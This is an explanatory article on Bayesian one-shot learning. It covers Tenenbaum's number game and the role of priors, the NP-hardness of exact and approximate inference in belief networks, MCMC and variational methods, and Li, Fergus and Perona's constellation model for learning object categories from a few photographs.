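# Bayesian one-shot learning: intractable inference and the choice of priors

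## How a Bayesian learner generalises from one example

One-shot learning means learning a new concept well enough to use it from a single example, as when someone who has seen one pangolin recognises the next. Few-shot learning allows a handful of examples. In the Bayesian approach to both, the learner starts with a probability for every explanation it can consider, then revises those probabilities after seeing an example. Cognitive scientists use this approach to model how people learn words and categories, and machine-learning researchers use it to build systems that need little data. The approach is limited because the calculations become too long to carry out when the explanations are complex, and because there is no accepted rule for choosing the starting probabilities for an unfamiliar problem.

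Most statistical models learn by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values that make the observed data as probable as possible. This breaks down with only one example. Fitting a bell curve with an adjustable centre and width to a single observation, 16, puts the centre at 16 and shrinks the width to zero, which rules out every other number. In *On Inductive Logic*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1945) objected similarly to reading probabilities straight off observed frequencies, because someone who had met three things, all with a certain property, would have to be certain that the next thing has it too.

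One example is compatible with many explanations. Fitting keeps only one of them, while a Bayesian learner keeps them all and gives each a weight. Simeone and Romano (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* that conventional training returns a single parameter value, whereas Bayesian training returns a distribution over parameter values. A wide distribution indicates that there are too few data.

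### Bayes' rule

The hypothesis space is the set of all explanations a learner is able to consider. Write h for one of them and x for the observed data. The prior, P(h), is the probability of h before the new data are in. The likelihood, P(x | h), is the probability of those data if h is true. Bayes' rule turns the two into the posterior, the probability of h after the data:

P(h | x) = P(x | h) × P(h) / P(x)

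The denominator is the marginal likelihood. It adds up prior times likelihood over the whole hypothesis space, or integrates it where the hypotheses form a continuum:

P(x) = Σ P(x | h′) × P(h′), summed over every hypothesis h′

This sum is the same for every h, so it does not affect the ranking. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1. Without the sum, a learner can work out that one hypothesis is three times as probable as another, but not the probability of either.

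Usually the learner wants a prediction about a new case y more than it wants a verdict on the hypotheses. The posterior predictive distribution supplies this by letting every hypothesis contribute in proportion to its posterior:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | h) × P(h | x), summed over every hypothesis h

Using only the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, takes less computation. This loses little accuracy when one hypothesis has nearly all the probability, but that is rare after one example.

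### The number game

Tenenbaum (1999), in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, studied this with a game small enough to work through by hand. A hidden rule accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The learner sees one or more accepted numbers, drawn at random, and must judge which others the rule would accept.

Suppose the learner sees 16 and considers four hypotheses: powers of two from 2 to 64, squares, multiples of four, and even numbers. Each has a prior of 1/4. Since the example is drawn at random from the hidden set, the likelihood of 16 under each hypothesis is 1 divided by the size of its set. Prior times likelihood is 1/24 for powers of two and 1/200 for even numbers. The four products add up to the marginal likelihood, about 0.082, and dividing each product by this total gives the posteriors in the fourth column below. The last two columns show the results of changing the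 prior and then adding data.

| Hypothesis | Members | Likelihood of 16 | Posterior, equal priors | Posterior, prior on "even" 20 times larger | Same unequal priors, after 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | 6 | 1/6 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.996 |
| Squares | 10 | 1/10 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Multiples of four | 25 | 1/25 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 1/50 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.004 |

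With equal priors, smaller sets that contain the example have higher posteriors. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. A smaller set has fewer numbers to draw from, so each is more likely to be drawn. The set of even numbers contains 16 and 49 others, so the chance of drawing 16 from it is 1 in 50.

The predictions are graded. The number 32 belongs to every set except the squares, so its probability of acceptance is 0.69. The probability is 0.49 for 36, 0.31 for 9, and 0.06 for 10, which only "even numbers" contains. A learner using the MAP estimate would accept 32 and reject the other three, with no sign that the choice had been close.

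This inference depends on how the example was chosen. If someone had picked 16 from the hundred numbers without regard to the rule and then reported that the rule accepts it, the likelihood would be 1 under all four hypotheses, and the posteriors would stay at 0.25. Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, a textbook treatment of the game, calls this weak sampling, and calls a random draw from inside the set strong sampling. Under weak sampling, positive examples alone can fail to distinguish between hypotheses. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, "powers of two" and "even numbers" would still be equally probable, and no further power of two would change that.

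Suppose the learner has a different prior because it has played before and found that "even numbers" turns up 20 times as often as any of the other three rules. The likelihoods are unchanged, but "even numbers" is now the most probable rule, at 0.57, and "powers of two" falls to 0.24. The probability that the rule accepts 10 rises from 0.06 to 0.57. After one example the answer still depends heavily on the prior, so two learners who see the same number and calculate correctly can disagree about what comes next if they started with different priors.

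More examples can undo this. The number 8 eliminates the squares and 2 eliminates the multiples of four, which leaves "even numbers" and "powers of two". Each example that fits both multiplies the odds in favour of "powers of two" by 50/6, or about 8.3. "Even numbers" started 20 to 1 ahead. After 16 its lead is down to 2.4 to 1, and after 8 the odds are 3.5 to 1 against it. They reach 29 to 1 after 2 and 241 to 1 after 64. The prior enters the calculation once, while the likelihood enters once per example, so the examples outweigh a merely lopsided prior fairly quickly.

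The learner needs a prior because likelihood alone can favour an implausible hypothesis. Murphy considers "powers of two except 32", which has five members and fits all four examples. Its likelihood is 1/625, against 1/1,296 for the plain powers of two, so the examples favour it by a factor of about two. A sensible learner still rejects it because its prior probability is low. Maximum likelihood ignores the prior, and Murphy notes that it picks "powers of four" when given 16 alone. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) also found this narrowness in the older language model o1-mini. If the hypothesis space contained every possible set, maximum likelihood would choose, from that one example, the set whose only member is 16.

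### Where the prior comes from, and whether people use one like it

Tenenbaum's model has 5,083 hypotheses instead of four. He chose which sets to include using earlier analyses of which digits people judge similar, which had found groupings by shared arithmetical property and by similar magnitude. His hypothesis space therefore has a few dozen mathematical sets (odds, primes, cubes, multiples, numbers ending in the same digit) and every interval of consecutive numbers. This choice sets the model's representation, which is the vocabulary of parts, features or operations in which a learner can write its hypotheses. A set with no short description in that vocabulary, such as the powers of two with one missing, is left out.

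Half of the prior probability is divided equally among the mathematical sets, and the other half is spread over the intervals, with medium-sized intervals favoured. There are 5,050 intervals, so each gets roughly a hundredth of one per cent, while each mathematical set gets about one and a half per cent. Tenenbaum treated the split between the two groups as an adjustable setting. A learner that had finished many games could instead estimate the split from those games, starting from a prior over possible splits, called a hyperprior. A prior whose settings are estimated from related tasks in this way is called a hierarchical prior.

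Eight people played the game, rating 30 test numbers on each trial. Given only 16, they rated most numbers about equally, with a mild preference for 8 over 9 and for 17 over 87. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near 1 and other numbers near 0. Given 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, they gave nearby numbers high ratings, which fell off within two or three of the extremes. The model reproduces all three patterns by averaging over the sets consistent with the examples, weighted by their probability. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, one small set dominates the average, so the model's predictions look like a rule. In the other two cases many overlapping sets share the probability, so its predictions are graded. The model's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings. A version that ignored set size accounted for 74%, and a version that always chose the smallest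 consistent set accounted for 47%.

Eight participants is a small sample, and the model has fitted larger ones less well. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, compared it with judgments on 51 sets of examples from a much bigger experiment and found a correlation of 0.66. A neural network that they first trained to copy the model and then adjusted to human answers reached 0.81. Given 66 and 78, for example, the Bayesian model favours "multiples of six", while people mostly think "even". Refitting the prior on every hypothesis to the human data raised the model's correlation only to 0.67, but refitting the likelihoods as well raised it to 0.78. Most of the mismatch therefore seems to come from how people weigh examples rather than from the prior.

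Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*. They used AI agents to search for better models of the same experiment, which has 272,700 responses, and the best model the agents found gives each example less weight than the ideal calculation does. If each example in the worked case above had half the weight (the square root of its likelihood), the final odds for "powers of two" would be 3.5 to 1 instead of 241 to 1.

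The order of examples also affects what people infer. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes how people who first see 30, 31 and 33 settle on "numbers around 30" and keep that hypothesis when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow, whereas people who see 31 late in the sequence settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. Bayes' rule gives the same result in either case because it multiplies the same likelihoods. The Bayesian model of the number game is therefore a good description of how an ideal learner would generalise from one example, but only a rough description of how people do.

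### Treating every set alike

Because generalisation depends so heavily on the prior, one might look for a prior that favours no hypothesis. If the hypotheses are the subsets of the numbers from 1 to 100, such a prior could assign equal probability to all 2^100 of them.

A learner that gives every subset of the numbers 1 to 100 the same prior cannot generalise. Suppose it has seen only 16. Swapping 32 and 87 in every subset leaves the same collection of subsets, with the same sizes and priors, so the learner must give both numbers the same probability. Under weak sampling that probability is exactly 1/2, since half of the subsets that contain 16 contain any other given number. Under strong sampling the size principle slightly favours smaller sets, and the probability is 49/99, or about 0.495. After the learner has seen 16, 8, 2 and 64, it is still about 0.48 for both 32 and 87, close to the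 1/2 it gave every number before seeing any examples.

Carnap found the same failure in a universe of 101 things and one property. If all 2^101 complete descriptions of which things have the property get equal weight, the probability that the last thing has it is 1/2, whether all or none of the other hundred have it. He wrote that adopting this weighting would amount to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

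Carnap preferred a weighting that looks just as impartial as equal weights on complete descriptions. It gives equal weight to each possible count of things with the property, then divides that weight equally among the arrangements with that count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of four things, which have 16 possible complete descriptions but only 5 possible counts. If the first three things all have the property, equal weights on descriptions give the fourth a probability of 1/2 of having it, and equal weights on counts give it 4/5. If the first hundred things all have the property, equal weights on counts give the next one a probability of 101/102.

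These two ways of being even-handed give very different results. The principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities wherever there is no reason to prefer one hypothesis, does not determine which to use, and Carnap rejected it because it leads to contradictions. He defended his own weighting by its consequences and admitted that nothing visible in its definition could justify it. In the number game, a learner that gives equal weight to each possible size of the hidden set can learn how full the set is, but it still assigns 32 and 87 the same probability. It can expect 32 more than 87 after seeing 16 only if its prior contains something about powers of two. The no-free-lunch theorems are a related result about learning methods in general.

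Summing over all 2^100 subsets is also impractical. There are roughly 1.3 × 10^30 of them, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to compute one marginal likelihood. The impartial prior doesn't need the sum, because its symmetry gives the answer directly. Only priors that favour some sets over others can generalise, and these have no such shortcut in general. Carnap had already noticed that his own calculations, though finite, were often too long for anyone to finish. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the work needed to solve it grows too fast with its size to be carried out, usually exponentially, and exact inference is provably intractable for many Bayesian models. Tenenbaum's model avoids this problem only because he cut the 2^100 sets down to 5,083 beforehand.

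When researchers cannot cut down the set of hypotheses, they approximate the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, takes a long random walk among the hypotheses, visiting each about as often as its posterior probability requires. Variational inference picks a simpler family of distributions and finds the member closest to the posterior. Amortised inference does most of the computation in advance by training a neural network on many artificial datasets until it can quickly give approximate posterior answers for new ones. Lake and colleagues did this for the number game with 100,000 artificial games, and on held-out sets of examples the network's answers correlated with the exact ones at 0.997. The trained network takes the examples as part of its input and predicts from them without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning.

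None of these methods repairs a bad prior. A prior can be bad because of misspecification, where the true process lies outside the hypothesis space or the model describes it badly. Suppose the hidden rule is "contains the digit 6" and the learner with the four hypotheses above, equally weighted, sees 16, 36 and 64, which all happen to be squares. The learner gives "squares" a posterior of 0.93 and cannot detect that the true rule is missing from its hypotheses.

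A prior can also suit the tasks it was built from but be wrong for a different task, a mismatch known as prior shift. In Murphy's example, most people would expect 400 to fit and 1183 not to if they were told that 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400 come from an arithmetic rule. They would expect the reverse if they were told that the same numbers are healthy cholesterol levels.

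## Why exact inference is intractable and what approximation can guarantee

The marginal likelihood takes the most computation in Bayes' rule because it is a sum over the whole hypothesis space. If a hypothesis consists of n yes-or-no choices, such as whether each feature in a photograph belongs to an object or to the background, the sum has 2^n terms. Thirty choices give about a billion terms, and sixty give about a billion billion.

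Continuous parameters turn the sum into an integral. The obvious way to compute it is to evaluate prior times likelihood at each point of a grid and add up the results. With 10 values per parameter and d parameters, the grid has 10^d points. Two parameters need 100 evaluations, but twenty need 10^20, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion evaluations per second. Even a small neural network has thousands of parameters. If the posterior lies within a tenth of each parameter's range, then with twenty parameters it occupies only 10^-20 of the space, so most of the evaluations would contribute almost nothing.

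Some integrals have exact formulas. When the prior on an unknown quantity and the noise in its measurement both follow bell curves, the posterior is also a bell curve, and its centre and width can each be calculated in one line of arithmetic. Some long sums are easy too, because symmetry can give the answer immediately, as with the prior that treats all subsets of 100 numbers alike. Showing that no shortcut works in general requires a proof, which Gregory Cooper published in 1990.

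### A logic formula inside a belief network

Cooper studied belief networks, or Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. Each variable is a node, with arrows running to it from its parents, the variables it directly depends on. Each variable also has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete state of the network is the product of the matching entries, one from each table. A hundred true-or-false variables with at most two parents each have 2^100 complete states, but their tables need no more than 400 rows in total.

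*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that inference in these networks is hard because they can encode satisfiability problems. In a satisfiability problem, we are given a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and must decide whether any assignment of values makes it true. To encode the formula (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3), for example, we make each variable a node without parents that is true with probability 1/2. We then add a node for each "and", "or" and "not", and fill its table with the ones and zeros of that connective's truth table. The last node, the output, is true exactly when the formula is.

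| x1 | x2 | x3 | x1 or x2 | not x1 or x3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | false | true | false |
| false | false | true | false | true | false |
| false | true | false | true | true | **true** |
| false | true | true | true | true | **true** |
| true | false | false | true | false | false |
| true | false | true | true | true | **true** |
| true | true | false | true | false | false |
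| true | true | true | true | true | **true** |

Four of the eight equally likely assignments satisfy the formula, so the output is true with probability 0.5. Kwisthout (2016) uses the same construction in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* to show that, in general, the probability is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n. Multiplying the exact probability by 2^n therefore gives the number of solutions, and even determining whether the probability is above zero solves the satisfiability problem.

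The example is also a small case of Bayesian learning. Suppose a learner observes that the output is true and wants to infer the inputs. The coin flips define the prior, the connectives define the likelihood, and 0.5 is the marginal likelihood. The posterior is uniform over the four satisfying rows, so the probabilities that x2 and x3 are true each rise from 0.5 to 0.75, while the probability for x1 stays at 0.5.

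### How hard the problem is

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows polynomially with the size of the input, for instance as the square or cube of that size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems with efficient algorithms. NP is the class in which a "yes" can be checked efficiently given a solution. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Inference in belief networks is NP-hard because it can be used to solve satisfiability, which is itself NP-hard.

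Exact inference is probably harder than deciding whether a solution exists, because it requires counting the solutions. Such counting problems form the class #P. Huggins notes that an efficient algorithm with access to a solver for the hardest problems in #P could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a large family of classes that includes NP.

These results imply intractability only if P ≠ NP, which most researchers believe but nobody has publicly proved. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) described the question as open on 25 November 2026, 55 years after it was posed. Three days later, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) still treated it as unresolved, but quoted the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson as feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

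The exponential-time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, held that the time needed to solve satisfiability problems with three variables per clause must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI proved it false in October 2026, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported. This does not make NP-hard problems easy. Kwisthout (2015), in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, had given the example of an algorithm that takes 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps, where n is the number of variables. Such an algorithm would refute the hypothesis but would still need 2^100 steps for a formula with a million variables.

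### Settling for an approximate answer

Some approximations are easy. We can estimate the probability that the output is true by repeatedly flipping the three coins and working out the output each time. After 10,000 repetitions, the fraction of true outputs will be within 0.01 of the true probability about 95% of the time. The number of repetitions needed depends on the acceptable error, not on the size of the network. Kwisthout credits this result to Max Henrion's work in 1986.

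An absolute error of 0.01 is of little use when the probability is tiny. A formula with 100 variables and one solution has an output probability of 2^-100, and sampling would almost certainly return 0, the same answer as for a formula with no solution. A relative guarantee, which keeps the estimate within a fixed factor of the truth, would distinguish the two formulas and so solve satisfiability. No efficient algorithm can provide such a guarantee unless P = NP.

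Learning needs the probability of a hypothesis given what the learner has observed, and even absolute error guarantees fail for such conditional probabilities. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an absolute error smaller than 1/2 on every network. A learner can guarantee an error of at most 1/2 by always answering 0.5. The hardness result holds even with a single observed variable and at most three parents per node.

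Adding a fourth coin, x0, to the worked example shows why. Let the output be true either when x0 is true and the formula is satisfied, or when x0 is false and x1, x2 and x3 are all true. The output is then true in 5 of the 16 states, and x0 is true in 4 of those 5, so after observing a true output the learner should give x0 a probability of 4/5. If the formula had no solutions, that probability would be 0. Now suppose we add ten more coins, which don't affect the output when x0 is true but must all come up true for the output to be true when x0 is false. Each solution of the formula then accounts for 1,024 states with a true output, while x0 is false in only one such state. The probability of x0 is at least 1,024/1,025 if the formula has any solution and 0 if it has none, so an estimate accurate to within 0.49 would reveal whether one exists.

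Huggins reports that even an efficient randomised algorithm could succeed with high probability only if every problem in NP belonged to a class that most theorists think is no larger than P. In 1996, Dan Roth strengthened part of the result by showing that approximating these probabilities within a fixed factor is as hard as the counting problems in #P.

Instead of computing probabilities, a learner could look only for the MAP estimate, the single most probable hypothesis. Solomon Shimony proved in 1994 that finding it is NP-hard, as is finding any assignment whose posterior probability exceeds a fixed threshold. In 1998 Ashraf Abdelbar and Sandra Hedetniemi showed that no efficient algorithm can always come within a constant factor of the highest probability, even when every variable is binary and has at most three parents. Kwisthout showed in 2015 that no efficient algorithm can guarantee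 the correct value of even one variable in the most probable assignment. These results again assume that P and NP differ.

### Networks on which inference is easy

The proofs rely on being able to connect variables in any pattern, but many networks have a simpler structure. Suppose 100 true-or-false variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, and the learner wants the probability that the last is true. Adding up the probabilities of every combination of earlier values would take about 2^99 terms. But the learner can calculate the second variable's probability from the first's, the third's from the second's, and so on, with four multiplications at each link and about 400 in all.

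Tree width measures how far a network departs from this ideal. Finding it involves linking all the parents of each node to one another, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and adding further links until every loop of more than three nodes has a shortcut across it. The tree width is one less than the size of the largest fully linked group of nodes, when the added links are chosen to make that group as small as possible. A chain has a tree width of 1. The standard exact method, published by Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter in 1988, uses a table for each such group. For 100 binary variables and a tree width of 3, about 100 tables with at most 16 entries each are enough. At a tree width of 50, one table could need 2^51 entries, or about two million billion.

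Low tree width is therefore sufficient for efficient exact inference, provided each variable has few possible values. In 2010 Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag proved that it was also necessary when the probabilities may be arbitrary, but their proof assumed the exponential-time hypothesis and so no longer stands. Some problems remain hard even at low tree width. For example, finding the most probable values of some hidden variables while summing over others is NP-hard even on networks without loops.

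In 1997, Dagum and Luby made approximation tractable by restricting a network's probabilities instead of its connections. Their restriction concerns the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities that a node's table gives the same value as the parents vary. This ratio is infinite for a logical connective, whose entries are 1 and 0, and 9 for a noisy version that gives the right result nine times in ten. If the largest such ratio in the network is modest and there are few observed variables, a sampling algorithm can approximate conditional probabilities within a chosen factor in polynomial time. Huggins concludes that determinism is the obstacle, since a network without near-certain links cannot reproduce a logic formula.

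Kwisthout reports that without the limit on observations, the problem is again NP-hard for every ratio above 1, presumably because many weak clues can together be as decisive as a certain one. A single photograph contains thousands of pixels, and each is an observation, so a system that learns from one image may still fall outside the guarantee.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

The simplest way to sample from a posterior is to draw complete states from the prior and throw away those that disagree with the observations. In the worked example half the draws survive. If only one state in a billion matches the data, a billion draws yield about one usable sample, and a prior over images would almost never generate the exact picture that the learner has seen. MCMC avoids this by moving from one plausible hypothesis to another:

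1. Start with any hypothesis that is compatible with the data.
2. Pick a small change at random, such as switching one variable from true to false.
3. Compute prior times likelihood for the current hypothesis, A, and for the altered one, B.
4. Move to B with probability B/(A + B), writing A and B for those two products. Otherwise stay put.
5. Record the current hypothesis and return to step 2.

The marginal likelihood would divide both A and B, so it cancels and we don't have to compute it. If the walk visits each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability, it moves from A to B at a rate proportional to A × B/(A + B) and from B to A at the same rate, so the rule keeps these frequencies unchanged. If small changes can eventually lead from any hypothesis to any other, the walk approaches these frequencies from any starting point.

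If the formula above is observed to output true, the walk can go from (false, true, false) to (false, true, true), then to (true, true, true) and (true, false, true), changing one variable at each step. In the long run, it spends a quarter of its time in each of these four states. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) analyses a walk of this kind as movement along the edges of a cube with one dimension per variable, and proves that it samples the exact posterior only in the limit of infinitely many steps.

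The number of steps needed depends on the shape of the posterior. Suppose three variables nearly always agree, so that "all true" and "all false" each have a probability of almost 1/2 and the six mixed states have a probability of one in a million each. A walk that starts at "all false" has to pass through mixed states to reach "all true". Each attempt to leave "all false" has about a two-in-a-million chance of success, and two out of three excursions return there before reaching "all true". The crossing therefore takes about 1.5 million steps on average, even though there are only eight states. A run of 10,000 steps would most likely never leave "all false", and the estimated probability that each variable is true would be 0 instead of 1/2.

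Statisticians call this slow mixing between separated modes, where a mode is a peak of the posterior. A single run doesn't reveal the problem, because the walk looks steady while it stays inside one mode. Starting several walks in different places can expose it, but only if at least one starts near a mode that the others have missed. One example often leaves several very different explanations plausible, so one-shot learning is prone to this kind of posterior.

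Dagum and Chavez guaranteed fast convergence when the variables depend on each other weakly. In their analysis, each node has a factor for how much its unobserved parents can change its probabilities, and these factors are multiplied across the network. The guaranteed running time grows with the fourth power of the product. If the product grows only polynomially with the size of the network, so does the running time, even though exact inference on such networks is still NP-hard. This condition is demanding, since twenty nodes with a factor of 2 each have a product of about a million, whose fourth power is about 10^24. A walk may converge much sooner than the bound, but the theorem gives no way to confirm that it has.

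### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the random walk with optimisation, searching a simpler family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. In a common choice of family, the variables are independent, so a distribution over n binary variables can be described with n numbers instead of 2^n − 1.

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Measuring it directly would require the posterior, which is the thing the modeller cannot compute. An identity gets around this. For any distribution q over the hypotheses,

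log P(x) = Σ q(h) × log [P(x | h) × P(h) / q(h)] + KL(q ‖ posterior)

The left-hand side does not depend on q, so any change to q that raises the sum lowers the divergence by the same amount. The sum contains only the prior, the likelihood and q. The algorithm starts with some member of the family, adjusts its settings to raise the sum, and stops when no small adjustment raises it further. Because the divergence is never negative, the sum is also a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, log P(x).

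Variational inference gives no general guarantee that q is close to the posterior. In the example of the three variables that nearly always agree, a q that treats the variables as independent cannot represent their dependence. If q gives each variable a probability of 1/2 of being true, it puts three quarters of its probability on mixed states that the posterior almost excludes, and the divergence is about 8.5. If q puts all its probability on "all false", the divergence is only 0.69. Minimising the divergence therefore favours a distribution that ignores half of the posterior, and which half depends on where the optimiser started. The bound on the marginal likelihood is then half the true value.

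Running the algorithm for longer does not remove this bias. A slow MCMC walk would eventually reach "all true", but the variational optimisation has already converged. A richer family of approximations can reduce the bias but is harder to optimise. Even when the posterior has a single peak, assuming independence tends to make the approximation overconfident. For two parameters whose posterior is bell-shaped with a correlation of 0.9, the best independent approximation has the right centre but only 19% of each parameter's true variance.

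### Whether approximation cures intractability

Many cognitive scientists thought the success of such algorithms answered the complexity results. They argued that people cannot carry out an NP-hard calculation in a fraction of a second, but that the mind only has to approximate it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, objected that "approximation by itself cannot guarantee tractability". A Bayesian model defined for arbitrary inputs is usually NP-hard to approximate as well as to compute exactly. If an algorithm is fast and accurate in simulations, the simulated inputs must belong to an easier subset. In their view, the model is incomplete until someone specifies that subset.

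NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs, but we can't tell from NP-hardness alone how often those inputs arise. The networks in the proofs encode arbitrary logic formulas with exact connectives, and there is little reason to expect that a child learning the word "dog" would have to do inference on one. Kwisthout himself acknowledged in 2015 that approximation algorithms often seem to do reasonably well on networks of high tree width, and that nobody knew whether this had a firm theoretical basis.

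The most developed defence of approximation is *Rational approximations to rational models* (Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro, 2010). They proposed that psychologists treat the sampling algorithms of statistics as hypotheses about mental processes, and tested the idea on a Bayesian model of how people sort objects into categories. Exact inference in that model has to consider every way of dividing the objects into groups. One alternative they tested, a particle filter, keeps a small number of candidate groupings and updates them as each object arrives. A filter with just one candidate described human judgments well. Its results, like people's judgments, also depend on the order in which objects appear, whereas exact inference in the model gives the same result for any order.

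That finding supports a particular algorithm as a model of people, but it does not show that the algorithm approximates the Bayesian answer well. The theorems behind these methods guarantee convergence given unlimited computation, and a filter with one candidate uses very little. More generally, *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014) argues that when a shortcut and the ideal calculation give different outputs, a theorist has to decide which of them predicts what people will do. If the shortcut does, then the theory is the function that the shortcut computes, and evidence for it counts against the ideal calculation.

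Another suggestion is that evolution or long learning has done the calculation in advance. Storing the answer to every possible input would avoid the calculation, but people understand sentences and categorise objects that nobody has met before, and no stored list could cover them all. Amortised inference trains a network beforehand. Unlike a stored list, the network can generalise, but its accuracy on unfamiliar inputs is not guaranteed either.

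In *Approximating Bayes?*, the philosopher Arnon Levy (2025) questions whether it is clear what it means for a mind to approximate one computation by carrying out another. He finds problems with each of three interpretations, and argues that this weakens one of the main reasons for adopting the Bayesian approach in cognitive science. The difficulty is less serious for an engineer, who can compare an algorithm's output with the exact posterior on small problems and does not have to show that the two computations work the same way. On large problems, though, the exact posterior is usually unavailable. *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis* takes a different approach, proposing a notion of rationality suited to agents with limited computation.

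Kwisthout and van Rooij (2013), in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, use an example to show what a justified claim of tractability would look like. The task is to find the explanation that is best under the most settings of some unobserved background variables. Their algorithm samples settings at random, finds the best explanation for each, and takes a majority vote. With two competing explanations, if nine settings in ten favour the same one, five samples give the wrong winner less than 1% of the time. If the split is 51 to 49, the same reliability takes more than 13,000 samples, and as the margin shrinks further, the number of samples needed can become exponential in the number of background variables. The method is efficient when the majority is clear, the tree width is low and each variable has few values. Kwisthout and van Rooij offer some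 evidence that human beliefs meet these conditions, but they know of no study that has directly measured how clear the majority is.

The worst-case reply is correct that hardness proofs do not rule out fast inference on natural problems. But it implies that success depends on which problems arise, as Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argued. Approximation can greatly reduce the computation needed for a restricted problem, as the results on weakly dependent networks show, but the guarantee comes from the restriction. Kwisthout showed in 2015 that, under some further constraints, a randomised algorithm can efficiently find the most probable explanation when that explanation has a high probability. One-shot learning tends not to meet this condition, because after one example the probability is often spread over many explanations.

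Designers of one-shot learning systems therefore restrict the problem before they choose an algorithm. Tenenbaum's list of 5,083 number sets keeps the sum short enough to compute directly. Limiting an object to a handful of parts has a similar effect, and letting each part depend on only a few others keeps the treewidth low. This is one reason so many of these systems use hand-designed representations. A restriction chosen to make inference tractable also becomes part of the prior, because every hypothesis it excludes has probability zero, which no later example can raise.

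## Recognising objects in photographs with priors from earlier categories

*A Bayesian Approach to Unsupervised One-Shot Learning of Object Categories* (Li, Fergus and Perona, 2003) described a system that could learn to detect a new kind of object from one to five photographs. Other systems of the time typically needed thousands, because a model flexible enough to describe both frogs and skateboards has hundreds of parameters. The researchers trained models of three kinds of object in the usual way, turned the results into a prior, and used it to learn a fourth. *One-Shot Learning of Object Categories* (Li, Fergus and Perona, 2006) gave a fuller account and extended the tests to 101 categories.

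### Four parts and 107 parameters

The system describes an object with a constellation model, a handful of parts that each have a typical look and sit in a typical arrangement. For a face, the parts might turn out to be the eyes, the nose and a corner of the mouth. Nobody marks these parts in the training images, and the labels indicate only that the object appears somewhere in the picture.

A feature detector picks out regions of each photograph that stand out from their surroundings, about 20 per image in the experiments. The program shrinks each region to a greyscale patch of 11 by 11 pixels and compresses the 121 brightness values into 10 numbers. After that, it uses only the regions' positions, sizes and 10-number descriptions. If the detector finds no regions on the object, the later calculations cannot recover the missing information.

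Each of the four parts has 10 appearance numbers, and each number has a bell curve with a mean and a variance, so appearance takes 4 × 10 × 2 = 80 parameters. For shape, the model measures the positions of the other three parts from the leftmost one, in units of the leftmost part's size, so the object's location and size in the photograph don't matter. Those three positions have six coordinates, and their joint bell curve has 6 means and 21 variances and covariances, which brings the total to 107 parameters. The shape distribution is tight for faces, because eyes and noses are arranged similarly from one face to the next, and looser for zebras, though their stripes make the appearance distribution tight.

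To decide whether a new photograph contains the object, the system calculates how probable the photograph's features are if the object is present and how probable they are if everything in the picture is clutter. It reports a detection when the ratio of the first probability to the second exceeds a threshold.

### Matching features to parts

The regions in a photograph are not labelled with the parts they correspond to, so the system has to add up the probabilities of every possible assignment. Each assignment chooses one region for each part and leaves the rest to the background. With N regions and P parts, there are N^P assignments if any region can be assigned to any part. A typical image, with 20 regions and four parts, has 20^4 = 160,000.

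Li and colleagues cut this number by requiring the parts to run from left to right. Each set of four regions then has only one permitted order, and no region can be assigned to two parts, which leaves 4,845 assignments. A model with independent links between parts, arranged in a tree, would need far fewer steps.

| Regions | Parts | All assignments | Left-to-right assignments | Order of steps for a tree-shaped model (N² × P) |
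|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 160,000 | 4,845 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 4 | 10^8 | 3.9 million | 40,000 |
| 100 | 7 | 10^14 | 16 billion | 70,000 |

The joint Gaussian for shape links every part to every other, so the model doesn't get the reduction in computation that low tree width allows. Li and colleagues called the matching step a major computational bottleneck. They kept the full set of links because a tree would also have required deciding which parts to connect. In the experiments they limited the model to four parts, although they expected more parts to improve recognition when there were enough training images.

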